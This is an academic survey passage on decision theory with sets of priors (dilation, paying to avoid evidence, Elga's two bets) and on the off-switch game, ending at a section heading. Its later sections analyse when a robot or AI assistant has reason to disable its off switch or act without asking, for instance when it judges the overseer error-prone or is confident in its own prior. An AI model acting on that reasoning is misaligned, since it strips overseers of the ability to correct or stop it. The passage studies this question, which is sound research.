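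*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X contains ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without learning which urn was selected, an agent expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 from the bet. An agent that learns the urn first will bet only on X, so it expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If X instead contains eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 on X and −0.2 on Y. The agent that learns the urn first then expects 1.1, which is still more than the 1 it would expect without learning.

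The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates by conditional probability, and is certain in advance that it will do both. Learning must not change which state obtains, which options are available, or their utilities. Hearing who the murderer is before reading a detective novel violates the last condition, because it lowers the utility of reading the book.

The agent must also be able to identify its evidence correctly. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye discusses a clock with one hand and four unmarked positions, here numbered 1 to 4. A glance shows only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. The agent can bet on an even or an odd position, winning $0.40 if it is right and losing $0.60 if it is wrong. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves positions 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses.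 It loses in the same way at every other position, so even a precise Bayesian would do better not to look.

### Two urns and dilation

Bradley and Steele then change what the agent knows about the urns. Each urn holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Under every prior in its set, the probabilities of drawing black from X and from Y add up to 1. Since the coin is fair, the probability of drawing black is exactly 0.5, and the bet is worth exactly 1.

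If the agent learns that the coin selected X, it updates each prior separately. The probability of black given X can be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent's credence in black widens from exactly 0.5 to the interval [0, 1], and the bet's expectation, which was 1, now ranges from −1 to 3. Learning that the coin selected Y has the same effect. This effect, in which a precise credence becomes an interval whatever the agent learns, is called dilation.

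A maxmin agent that reasons backwards starts with its last choice. After learning the urn, it will decline the bet, because betting will have a lower expectation of −1 and declining will have 0. Learning is therefore worth 0 to it now. If it pays *d* to avoid learning, it will take the bet, and the result is worth 1 − *d* to it now. So it will pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant.

The bet is attractive before the agent learns which urn the coin selected because it is hedged. If X has few black marbles, then Y has many, and the coin gives each urn an equal chance. Learning which urn was selected removes this hedge.

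Dilation can change a choice even when the interval stays narrower than [0, 1]. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler give an example in which seeing how a fair coin lands widens the probability of an event from 0.5 to [0.1, 0.9]. Before the toss, a maxmin agent prefers an even-money bet of $1 on the event, which has an expected value of $0, to a certain loss of $0.50. After the agent sees the coin land, the bet's lower expectation is −$0.80, so the agent takes the certain loss.

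Good's theorem still holds for each prior in the two-urn set. Bradley and Steele illustrate this by treating the set as a committee. Mrs Black thinks that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White thinks that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black could make the later choice alone, learning would be worth 1.5 to her, because she would bet on X and decline on Y. Mr White would do the opposite and would also expect 1.5. But the committee decides by maxmin and will decline whatever it learns, so both members would rather pay to avoid learning. Each would find learning useful only if he or she controlled the later choice.

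### When avoiding evidence is optional

Bradley and Steele argue that maxmin is at fault and that maximality, which they call the non-dominated-set rule, does better. After the agent learns which urn it is, maximality permits either betting or declining, because betting is better under some priors and declining is better under others. The agent can't predict which it will choose, so learning has several possible values under each prior. For Mrs Black, betting is worth 3 if the urn is X and −1 if it is Y, and declining is worth 0. Learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on whether the agent would bet on learning that the urn is X and whether it would bet on learning that it is Y.

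To apply maximality at the earlier stage, Bradley and Steele exclude an option only if, under every prior, the best it could lead to is worse than the worst some alternative could lead to. Paying *d* to remain ignorant is worth 1 − *d*. When *d* is small, this value is between −0.5 and 1.5, so the agent may either learn or pay.

They prove that maximality never forbids learning free evidence. Whatever the agent learns, the option that is best under a given prior remains permissible, since no alternative can beat it under that prior. One of the possible values of learning is therefore its expected value under that prior if the agent always goes on to choose the option that is best under it. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so not learning cannot exclude learning under any prior. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

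This rule improves on maxmin, but it permits some odd behaviour. In the two-urn case, it still lets an agent pay up to 1.5 to avoid learning which urn it is. An agent that pays 1.2 and then bets expects to lose 0.2 under every prior, while an agent that learns the urn and declines the bet is certain to get 0. The rule allows the payment because the agent might otherwise learn the urn and then bet badly.

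Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for sets of priors can avoid such permissions. They give a general argument against rules like maxmin, which rank all options but violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers "B if Z happens, otherwise C" to "A if Z happens, otherwise C". If it learns whether Z happened before choosing, it will choose A when Z has happened. This gives it the mixture it likes less, so it will pay something not to find out.

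Pedersen and Wheeler mention a possible exception. An agent could use E-admissibility to find the permitted options, then choose one that maximises expected utility under the least informative distribution. They report that this combination always respects the value of free evidence. It does so by letting one distribution decide whenever the priors disagree, which gives up much of the benefit of using a set of priors. Pedersen and Wheeler also doubt that seeking free evidence is a general requirement of rationality, given how much Good's theorem assumes about the agent's future beliefs and choices.

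### Keeping to a plan

The maxmin agent pays because it expects to abandon the plan it currently thinks is best. It could follow any of four plans after learning the urn. For each, *b* is the probability of black given X.

| Plan | Expected utility before learning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is X | 0.5 × (4*b* − 1) | −0.5 |
| Bet only if it is Y | 0.5 × (3 − 4*b*) | −0.5 |
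| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin selects the plan to bet whichever urn it is. An agent certain to carry out this plan expects 1 whether or not it learns, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid learning. Philosophers call such an agent resolute. An agent that predicts its later choices and works backwards from them is sophisticated.

Ye generalises the point. Free evidence adds plans without removing any, since the agent can always plan to ignore what it learns. If the agent is sure to follow the plan that looks best beforehand, the extra plans cannot make it worse off by its present standards. This also holds for evidence like the glance at the clock. The argument extends to comparisons between experiments, so a resolute agent should prefer a 90% reliable weather forecast to an 80% reliable one if both are free.

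For rules that permit several options, Ye also needs the condition that adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible. Maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility satisfy this condition, but minimax regret does not, as its choices on Troffaes's coin showed.

The objection to resolute choice is that it can require an agent to act against its preferences. After the resolute maxmin agent learns that the urn is X, maxmin favours declining the bet, but the agent must take it because it planned to. Ye leaves open whether rationality requires resoluteness, and suggests that the answer may depend on whether an agent is a single whole over time or a series of stages with separate interests. An agent can also make itself resolute by using a device that carries out its plan automatically. But in the two-urn case, even a resolute agent gains nothing from the evidence, because its plan doesn't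 depend on what it learns.

### Changing the set of priors

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) keep maxmin and prior-by-prior updating but require the agent's set of priors to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if, whenever the agent takes the probabilities of the possible evidence from one prior in the set and the probabilities conditional on each piece of evidence from any others, the combination is also in the set. The agent can then calculate an option's lower expectation in stages, finding the lowest expectation given each piece of evidence and then the lowest average of these numbers. It will therefore still be willing to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand.

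The two-urn set is not rectangular. Combining Mr White's opinion about X with Mrs Black's opinion about Y gives a prior under which neither urn contains any black marbles, although the agent knows there are ten. If the set includes all such combinations, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1 even before the agent learns which urn it is. A maxmin agent then declines the bet from the start and has no reason to avoid evidence.

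This makes the agent consistent, but it also makes the agent turn down a bet worth 1 under every prior that fits the facts. Epstein and Schneider recognise that a rectangular set may differ from the set of probability laws the agent thinks possible, because they intend the set to represent the agent's preferences. A set is also rectangular only for a particular order of learning, so one designed for learning the urn first may not suit a case where other evidence arrives first.

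Another proposal is that some cases of dilation come from misdescribing what the agent knows. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, show that dilation requires dependence between the evidence and the event whose probability widens. Priors that put the event's probability near the bottom of the widened range must treat the two as negatively correlated, and priors that put it near the top must treat them as positively correlated. If the agent knows that they are independent and the set records this, dilation cannot occur. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper when the set correctly records what the agent knows about how the events are related, and improper when it doesn't.

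Pedersen and Wheeler's main example has a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses both and announces only whether the results match. Roger White thinks the credence that the fair coin landed heads should stay at 0.5, because learning whether it matches a coin of unknown bias seems uninformative. James Joyce thinks the credence should dilate, or spread from 0.5 to a range of values. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that an agent can consistently hold that the announcement is irrelevant to its estimate, even though the announcement and the fair coin's result are not fully independent.

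Their solution has a drawback. Suppose the second coin lands heads with probability *q* and each prior treats the tosses as independent. Both coins land heads with probability *q*/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − *q*)/2. If the tosses match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is therefore *q*. To avoid dilation, the agent has to stop treating the tosses as independent under every prior or give up some of its ignorance about *q*.

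The diagnosis also seems to help little with the two urns. The agent has no evidence that black is equally likely from each urn, and most ways of dividing the marbles make it more likely from one than the other. Its set of priors correctly reflects this, so the dilation is proper.

### Trusting a better-informed self

Dilation looks especially strange to anyone who thinks agents should match their present credences to those they expect to have after learning more. Before learning the urn, the agent knows that its credence in black will become [0, 1]. Adopting that interval now would require it to abandon a credence of exactly 0.5 that it has good reason to hold.

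Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes that deference should concern preferences rather than intervals. As in Bewley's theory, an agent prefers one option to another only if every prior in its set favours that option. An agent defers to an expert if, supposing the expert has such a preference, the agent shares it. Molinari proves that agents with sets of priors always defer to their own updated selves in this way, provided that no prior gives any possibility a probability of zero. This is because, if every prior favours an option given each of several pieces of evidence, every prior also favours it given that one of those pieces is true.

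This is like a choice between a fixed option and a sealed box. The box contains whatever the informed self prefers, or the fixed option if it has no preference. An agent that defers is willing to take the box. In the two-urn case, if the fixed option is the bet, the box also contains the bet, whichever urn the coin selects, because the informed priors disagree. The maxmin agent's loss therefore comes from how it chooses when its informed priors disagree, not from any option being better under all of them.

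Molinari's result is weaker than Good's theorem, since an agent that defers in this sense may still accept a loss to avoid evidence. The result also applies only to pairs of options. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of maxmin may find this notion of preference inadequate, because maxmin agents have preferences even where their priors disagree.

### Elga's two bets

An agent can run into trouble over a sequence of choices even if it learns nothing relevant between them. Elga describes an agent that knows it will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other.

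| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain, so Elga thinks refusing both would be irrational. A precise Bayesian with credence *h* in H values A at 15 − 25*h* and B at 25*h* − 10. A is worth taking if *h* is below 0.6 and B if *h* is above 0.4, so the Bayesian will always take at least one.

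Suppose instead that the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A alone then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B alone from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so to gain nothing.

One repair is to forbid any sequence of choices that is worse than another available sequence. An agent that has refused A would then have to accept B, while an agent that was never offered A could still refuse B. Elga objects that both agents face the same choice, with the same possible gains and losses, so it is hard to see why only one must accept. He concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

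Maxmin passes this test if the agent reasons backwards. After accepting A, it can accept B for a certain $5 or keep A alone, whose lower expectation is −$5, so it accepts B. After refusing A, it would refuse B and get nothing. It therefore accepts A and then B. The same backward reasoning makes a maxmin agent pay for ignorance about the urns. Elga's later list of corrections cites a note by Yoaav Isaacs on maximising minimal expected utility and work by Teddy Seidenfeld on the same rule.

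Other replies defend different rules or question the standard that Elga applies. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, presents a rule that gives the verdict Elga wants, but also constructs a more elaborate pair of choices that poses a harder problem. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences are too strong. Pedersen and Wheeler say that Elga confuses choosing a whole plan with choosing one step at a time. The two are equivalent for a precise Bayesian but can differ for an agent with a set of priors.

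Their distinction shows which agents are at risk of refusing both bets. If the agent chooses a complete plan, every rule excludes refusing both, since accepting both is $5 better under every prior. The risk arises only for an agent that uses a permissive rule at each step and isn't bound by an earlier plan. Elga's objection is strong against that agent, but it doesn't show that every agent with a set of priors will choose badly.

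### Sets that never narrow

Some sets of priors are so wide that evidence never narrows them, a problem known as belief inertia. Prior-by-prior updating removes a prior only if that prior assigned the evidence probability zero. Suppose the agent draws marbles from urn X, replacing each one, and one of its priors assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the ten marbles being black. After 900 black draws out of 1,000, that prior is still in the set and assigns probability 0.1 to the next draw being black.

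The problem does not depend on priors that are certain of one answer. Consider Joyce's coin, which could have any bias, and a family of priors described by two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, such a prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

The prior has the same effect as extra tosses the agent had already seen, and the larger *a* and *b* are, the less new tosses change the agent's credences. When *a* = *b* = 1, the prior is the even spread over biases. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the even spread gives a probability of 0.89 that the next toss lands heads. That probability is 0.009 with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10,000, and 0.999 with *a* = 10,000 and *b* = 1.

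As the tosses continue, the estimate from each of these priors will approach the coin's true bias. But if the set contains all of them, there are always some whose estimates the tosses so far have barely changed, and the interval for the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. A maxmin agent would therefore never accept a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, however many heads it had seen.

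The usual remedy is to leave out the priors that evidence changes least. Peter Walley proposed sets in which *a* + *b* has a fixed value. If that value is 2, the agent starts with an interval from 0 to 1, but after 90 heads in 100 tosses the interval is 0.88 to 0.90. If the value is 20, the interval after the same tosses is 0.75 to 0.92. The agent can then learn, but somebody has to choose the value, and evidence too weak to support a single prior is unlikely to settle that choice. An agent could instead discard priors that gave a very low probability to what it then observed. But it would no longer be updating by conditional probability alone, and it would need a cutoff for how low that probability can be.

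## The off-switch game and the value of asking

An agent with a single prior has a reason to look at free evidence before it chooses. If the agent is unsure what its overseer wants, the overseer's answer to a proposal is such evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to model when a robot would let a human switch it off. A robot that takes its goal for granted usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The model shows how uncertainty about the goal can change that.

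### Moves and payoffs

The robot moves first. It can act by carrying out a plan, abstain by switching itself off, or defer by proposing the plan and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Disabling the off switch counts as acting, since the robot then bypasses the human.

The plan is worth U to the human, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but has only a prior over the possible values of U. The human knows U, although she cannot simply write down her whole utility function for the robot.

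| Robot's move | If the human would approve | If the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Acting is worth E[U] to the robot, and abstaining is worth 0. A rational human approves the plan if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Taking expectations gives

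E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or abstaining. It is strictly better than both if the prior assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it in a 2019 book with an assistant that could book Alice an expensive hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the example before criticising the game. The assistant's prior for the hotel's value to Alice is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the result is worth 0.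 Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from preventing bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average loss of 20.

The assistant with the shared drive also gains by asking. If its credence that the firm wants the old files gone is 0.85, deleting them without asking has an expected value of 2.5, while asking an owner who knows what the firm wants has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5.

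The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose its prior for U is normal with a mean of 10. Deferring is then worth 7.6 more than acting if the standard deviation is 30, 0.83 more if it is 10, and only 0.04 more if it is 5. A confident robot still has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but a small drawback to asking or a slight doubt about the human's judgement could outweigh it.

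### Why the robot must be able to learn

Uncertainty about the goal doesn't change how a robot behaves if it can never learn more about that goal. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time, such a robot can replace its distribution over reward functions with their average and still behave the same way. If Alice's assistant can only book or do nothing, it makes the same choice whether it thinks the hotel is worth exactly 10 or worth 10 on average. The uncertainty matters once the assistant can ask. It then expects 10 from asking if it is certain that the hotel is worth 10, and 18 if it is uncertain.

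The human's answer must also depend on what she wants. If Alice approved with a fixed probability *p* regardless of the hotel's value, deferring would be worth *p* × E[U]. This always lies between 0, the value of abstaining, and E[U], the value of acting, so deferring could never beat the better of the two. If she tossed a fair coin, for example, asking about the hotel would be worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning striking the robot.

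Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier proposed changing a robot's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. A robot that treats the human's decision as information about U can instead strictly prefer to keep the switch working.

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

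### When the human makes mistakes

The theorem assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

To model mistakes, they suppose that the human approves a plan with probability

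π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to 0, she almost always approves good plans and rejects bad ones. As β grows, her decisions become more like coin tosses. For any given β, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's prior for U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring is better than the best alternative by

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and an override occurs when the human reverses the choice the robot would have made on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to approve better plans. The second is what the robot would lose from overrides if they were random. As σ shrinks, the first term vanishes, but the second may not. A robot that is certain of U will therefore defer only to a human who never errs.

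Neth considers mistakes that are equally likely whatever is at stake. In his version of the hotel example, the assistant's prior is uniform from −10 to 90, so it is 90% confident that Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer misleads with probability *e*, she approves a hotel she would like with probability 0.9 × (1 − *e*), and one she would dislike with probability 0.1 × *e*. The average values in these cases are 45 and −5. Deferring is therefore worth

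0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

This is more than 40 only if *e* is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Above that error rate, the assistant should book without asking.

The threshold depends on how much the assistant expects to gain from good plans and lose from bad ones. Let G be E[max(U, 0)] and L be E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting is worth G − L, and deferring is worth (1 − *e*) × G − *e* × L. Deferring is better than acting when

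*e* < L / (G + L)

In Neth's version, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. In Russell's version, G is 18 and L is 8, so the assistant should defer to Alice even if she is wrong 30% of the time. But Neth observes that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough prior would make the assistant stop deferring.

The severity of Alice's mistakes matters as well as their frequency. With Neth's prior and the human error model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant would keep asking Alice unless she was wrong more than about 8% of the time overall. At that rate, most of her mistakes would concern hotels worth close to 0 to her, so they would do little harm.

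Neth gives several reasons to expect misleading answers. The assistant may mishear Alice, or she may lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. He doubts that designers could solve this by building an agent that ignores these possibilities, because such an agent would do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

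### Hearing an answer and having to follow it

Neth's assistant satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem, so it never expects to do worse by learning something for free. It can still refuse to defer, because deferring also takes away an option. If Alice says no, the assistant can no longer book the hotel.

If *e* is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and still choose for itself, it would book the hotel whatever she said. After a refusal, the probability that she would like the hotel is 0.018/0.116, or about 16%. Since she would gain much more from a hotel she liked than lose from one she disliked, booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Hearing her answer before choosing is therefore worth 40, the same as booking without asking.

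An off switch is useful because it gives the human the final decision on whether the assistant acts. The assistant defers only if the human's error rate is low enough that the assistant would accept a refusal even if it could overrule the human. Above that rate, it has a reason to disable the switch.

One reply is that the assistant is then right not to defer, because it aims to do what is best for Alice and believes that a refusal would probably be a mistake, or at least that the hotel is worth the risk. Smitha Milli and colleagues similarly argued in 2017 that robots should not always obey people who behave irrationally. Neth grants that this reasoning looks acceptable if the assistant has a reasonable prior. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying the human's preferences correctly. If the human can err, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, unlike the case where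 she never errs and deferring is optimal under every prior. A good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

Neth also rejects the reply that such failures would be rare. He thinks that misleading answers are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

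Neth is right that the theorem doesn't guarantee deference once people can make mistakes. But a robot that is confident in its plan can still have good reason to defer if its prior gives proper weight to how bad failure would be. Suppose a plan gains 100 with probability 0.99 and loses 5,000 with probability 0.01. Then the expected gain G is 99 and the expected loss L is 50, so the robot should defer to a human who is wrong up to about a third of the time. The danger is greatest if the robot's prior leaves out the catastrophe or gives it far too low a probability.

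Neth also objects that some agents may not value information. An agent with a set of priors may avoid information, as the maxmin agent did with the two urns. Even an agent with a single prior may doubt that it will update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is often computationally intractable.

### Learning from stated preferences

The original game gives the robot a prior over U but does not model how the robot learned about the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a model of this learning. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another player, who then chooses an action. Here the human knows her utility function, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot starts with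 a prior over her possible utility functions and updates it on these choices. It then considers a new recipe. It can make the recipe without asking, propose it to her, or reject it in favour of the one she already uses.

The human is boundedly rational if she judges each option by its utility plus a random error. These errors affect both the choices in her message and her decision about the robot's proposal. Benavoli and colleagues prove the following results about when the robot should defer.

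| | Robot certain of her utility function | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

A rational human always picks the better option, so the results for her follow from the same argument as before. For a boundedly rational human, suppose the robot knows that the new recipe is worth 6 and the old one 5, and that her error in judging each has a standard deviation of 1. She will pick the better recipe 76% of the time, so deferring is worth 5.76, while making the new recipe without asking is worth 6.

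Now suppose the robot is uncertain and expects the new recipe to be better by only 1. If its estimate of the difference has a standard deviation of 1, deferring improves on the old recipe by 0.91, which is less than the 1 it expects from acting, so it should still act. If the standard deviation is 2, deferring yields an improvement of 1.26, so it should defer. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a boundedly rational human.

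Benavoli and colleagues treat a robot that doesn't defer as one that disables its off switch. This makes sense if the robot goes ahead with its plan, but less sense if it keeps the old recipe without asking, since there is then no plan for the human to stop.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy preferences generated from it. The simulated robot estimated the function in four ways. One method produced a single best estimate, which they compare to the output of an ordinary neural network. The other three represented the remaining uncertainty, two by approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution and one by sampling from it. The robot never deferred with the single estimate but sometimes did with the other three methods, which led to similar decisions.

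The result for the single estimate follows from the theorem, since a robot that ignores its uncertainty behaves as if it were certain. The comparison of the other methods is more informative because it suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty may be good enough. But the simulated human and robot had the same correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in real applications.

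Their model also bears on Neth's worry about strategic answers. They argue that the human has no incentive to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use this result to answer Neth in a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), though they expect that deception could arise among several humans and AI systems. They add that their model already allows for people who state the wrong preference by mistake. Neither point restores the guarantee, because whether the robot defers to a boundedly rational human still depends on how large her errors are.

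### The cost of asking

Asking takes up Alice's time. If that time is worth *c*, her assistant should ask only if the expected benefit is greater than *c*. In Russell's version of the hotel example, it should ask as long as *c* is below 8. If Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the limit falls to 5.4. In Neth's version, the assistant shouldn't ask if *c* is above 0.5, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

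Benavoli and colleagues penalise each message in their game, and deferring requires one more message than acting or abstaining. A robot that is certain of the human's utility function therefore never defers, even to a rational human, because deferring would gain it nothing and add a penalty. They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise messages. But if the owner of the shared drive told her assistant that there was no penalty for interrupting her, the assistant would have a reason to ask about every file it had the slightest doubt about.

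Designers might instead try to encourage deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a population of customers who each gave the robot a noisy signal of what they wanted. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually made it less useful, especially when it had many plans to choose from, because a robot that gives too little weight to what it has learned about a customer will often propose the wrong plan.

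### People who cannot rank the options

So far, the human has had a single utility function, even if she sometimes misjudged it. But a person may care about several things and have no settled way to trade them off. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing such a person to choose makes her look irrational. Developers often force such choices when they train reward models for language models, by showing people two answers and requiring them to pick the better one.

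Suppose a person values thoroughness and brevity. Answer A scores 8 for thoroughness and 3 for brevity, while answer B scores 4 and 6. She considers neither better overall. If she has to choose, she gives thoroughness a weight of *w*, which varies from one occasion to the next, and brevity 1 − *w*. She picks A when *w* is above 3/7. If *w* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick A about 76% of the time and B the rest. If one answer were better in both respects, she would always pick it.

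Benavoli and colleagues show that her choices then look approximately like those of someone who has one utility function and makes random errors. The apparent errors are larger when the two values conflict. A robot that fits a single function to her choices may conclude that A is worth 5.5 and B 5. If B is the status quo and the robot is certain of these values, it expects 5.38 from deferring, so it will choose A without asking. It treats her choice of B as an error to prevent, although she does not consider B worse. This is why Benavoli and colleagues call the current way of aligning AI systems "flawed from the start".

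Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several utility functions for the human, and it regards one option as better than another only if the first dominates the second. In the simplest version, this means being better according to every function. If the robot defers, the human approves the new option only if it dominates the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. No alternative dominates deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is certain of her utility functions. If the human makes errors, the earlier results still hold. A robot that is certain of her utility functions should not defer, and whether an uncertain robot should defer depends on the case.

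This result is weaker than the original theorem because it permits the robot to defer to a rational human but does not always require it to. If B is the status quo, deferring leaves the person with B, while acting gives her A. Since neither answer dominates the other, the comparison doesn't rule out acting without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when options are incomparable, but this requires a further rule favouring the status quo, much like Bewley's. They also expect a robot to defer more often when it has several utility functions to learn, because it will be more uncertain, but they do not prove this.

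In this model, the human's preferences are incomplete, but the robot has precise probabilities over her possible utility functions. Neth suggests that AI agents may need sets of priors. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an agent can use precise Bayesian learning to learn incomplete preferences. In one example, their method recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices, as far as choices can reveal them. But the robot must start with a single prior over the possible utility functions, and its evidence may not support one.

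## Acting, abstaining or deferring under a set of priors

Replacing a single prior with a set does not weaken the case for deferring to an overseer who never errs and can be consulted without loss. If a plan is worth U and doing nothing is worth 0, deferring yields max(U, 0). In every state, this is at least as much as acting or abstaining yields, so the comparison needs no probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues start their proof from this fact and use a prior only to take expectations.

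Deferring therefore has the highest expected utility under every prior in any set. It is the maxmin choice, its largest regret is 0, and it is permissible under both maximality and E-admissibility. If every prior gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, these rules permit only deferring.

The assistant with the shared drive puts the probability that the firm wants its old files gone between 0.6 and 0.95. Deleting them without asking has an expected utility between −10 and 7.5, while asking an owner who knows what the firm wants has an expected utility between 6 and 9.5, before subtracting the value of her time. A maxmin assistant compares asking with doing nothing, so it will ask as long as the time she loses is worth less than 6. An assistant with a single credence of 0.85 compares asking, at 8.5, with deleting, at 2.5, so it will also ask as long as her time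 is worth less than 6. With this owner, imprecision gives the assistant no extra reason to defer.

If ignorance is so extreme that the set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the plan being bad, deferring and abstaining both have a lower expectation of 0. A maxmin agent is then indifferent between them, and it will abstain if asking reduces its utility even slightly.

### An overseer of unknown reliability

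Overseers make mistakes, and an agent may not know how often. Suppose Alice's assistant now has two priors for U, the hotel's value to her. U is uniform from −40 to 60 under the favourable prior and from −60 to 40 under the unfavourable one. Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is worth to her. The assistant knows only that *e* is between 0 and 0.5.

The favourable prior comes from Russell's version of the example, in which good bookings add 18 to the expected value of booking and bad ones subtract 8. Deferring is therefore worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*. Under the unfavourable prior, good bookings add 8 and bad ones subtract 18, so deferring is worth 8 − 26*e*.

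| Option | Favourable prior | Unfavourable prior | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 18 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Defer | 18 − 26*e* | 8 − 26*e* | −5 | 18 | 5 |

Under maxmin, the agent abstains, because deferring is worth −5 if the unfavourable prior is right and Alice's answers are no better than chance. Under minimax regret, it defers, because deferring is never worth more than 5 less than the best option, while acting and abstaining can each be worth 18 less than deferring to an Alice who never errs.

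Maximality and E-admissibility permit all three options. Deferring is best under both priors if *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. Above that, acting is best under the favourable prior and abstaining is best under the unfavourable one. The Hurwicz rule, which weights the lower expectation by *a* and the upper by 1 − *a*, selects deferring unless *a* is above 18/23, or about 0.78. None of these rules requires the assistant to book without asking.

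Choosing at random between acting and deferring does not help a maxmin assistant here, although randomising did help in Troffaes's coin example. Both options have their lowest expected value under the same unfavourable prior, so neither can offset the other's worst case.

If the assistant knows that *e* stays below 8/26, deferring has a positive lower expectation and maxmin selects it. All the other rules also select it, because deferring is then best under every prior in the set.

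### Doubts about the overseer and doubts about the goal

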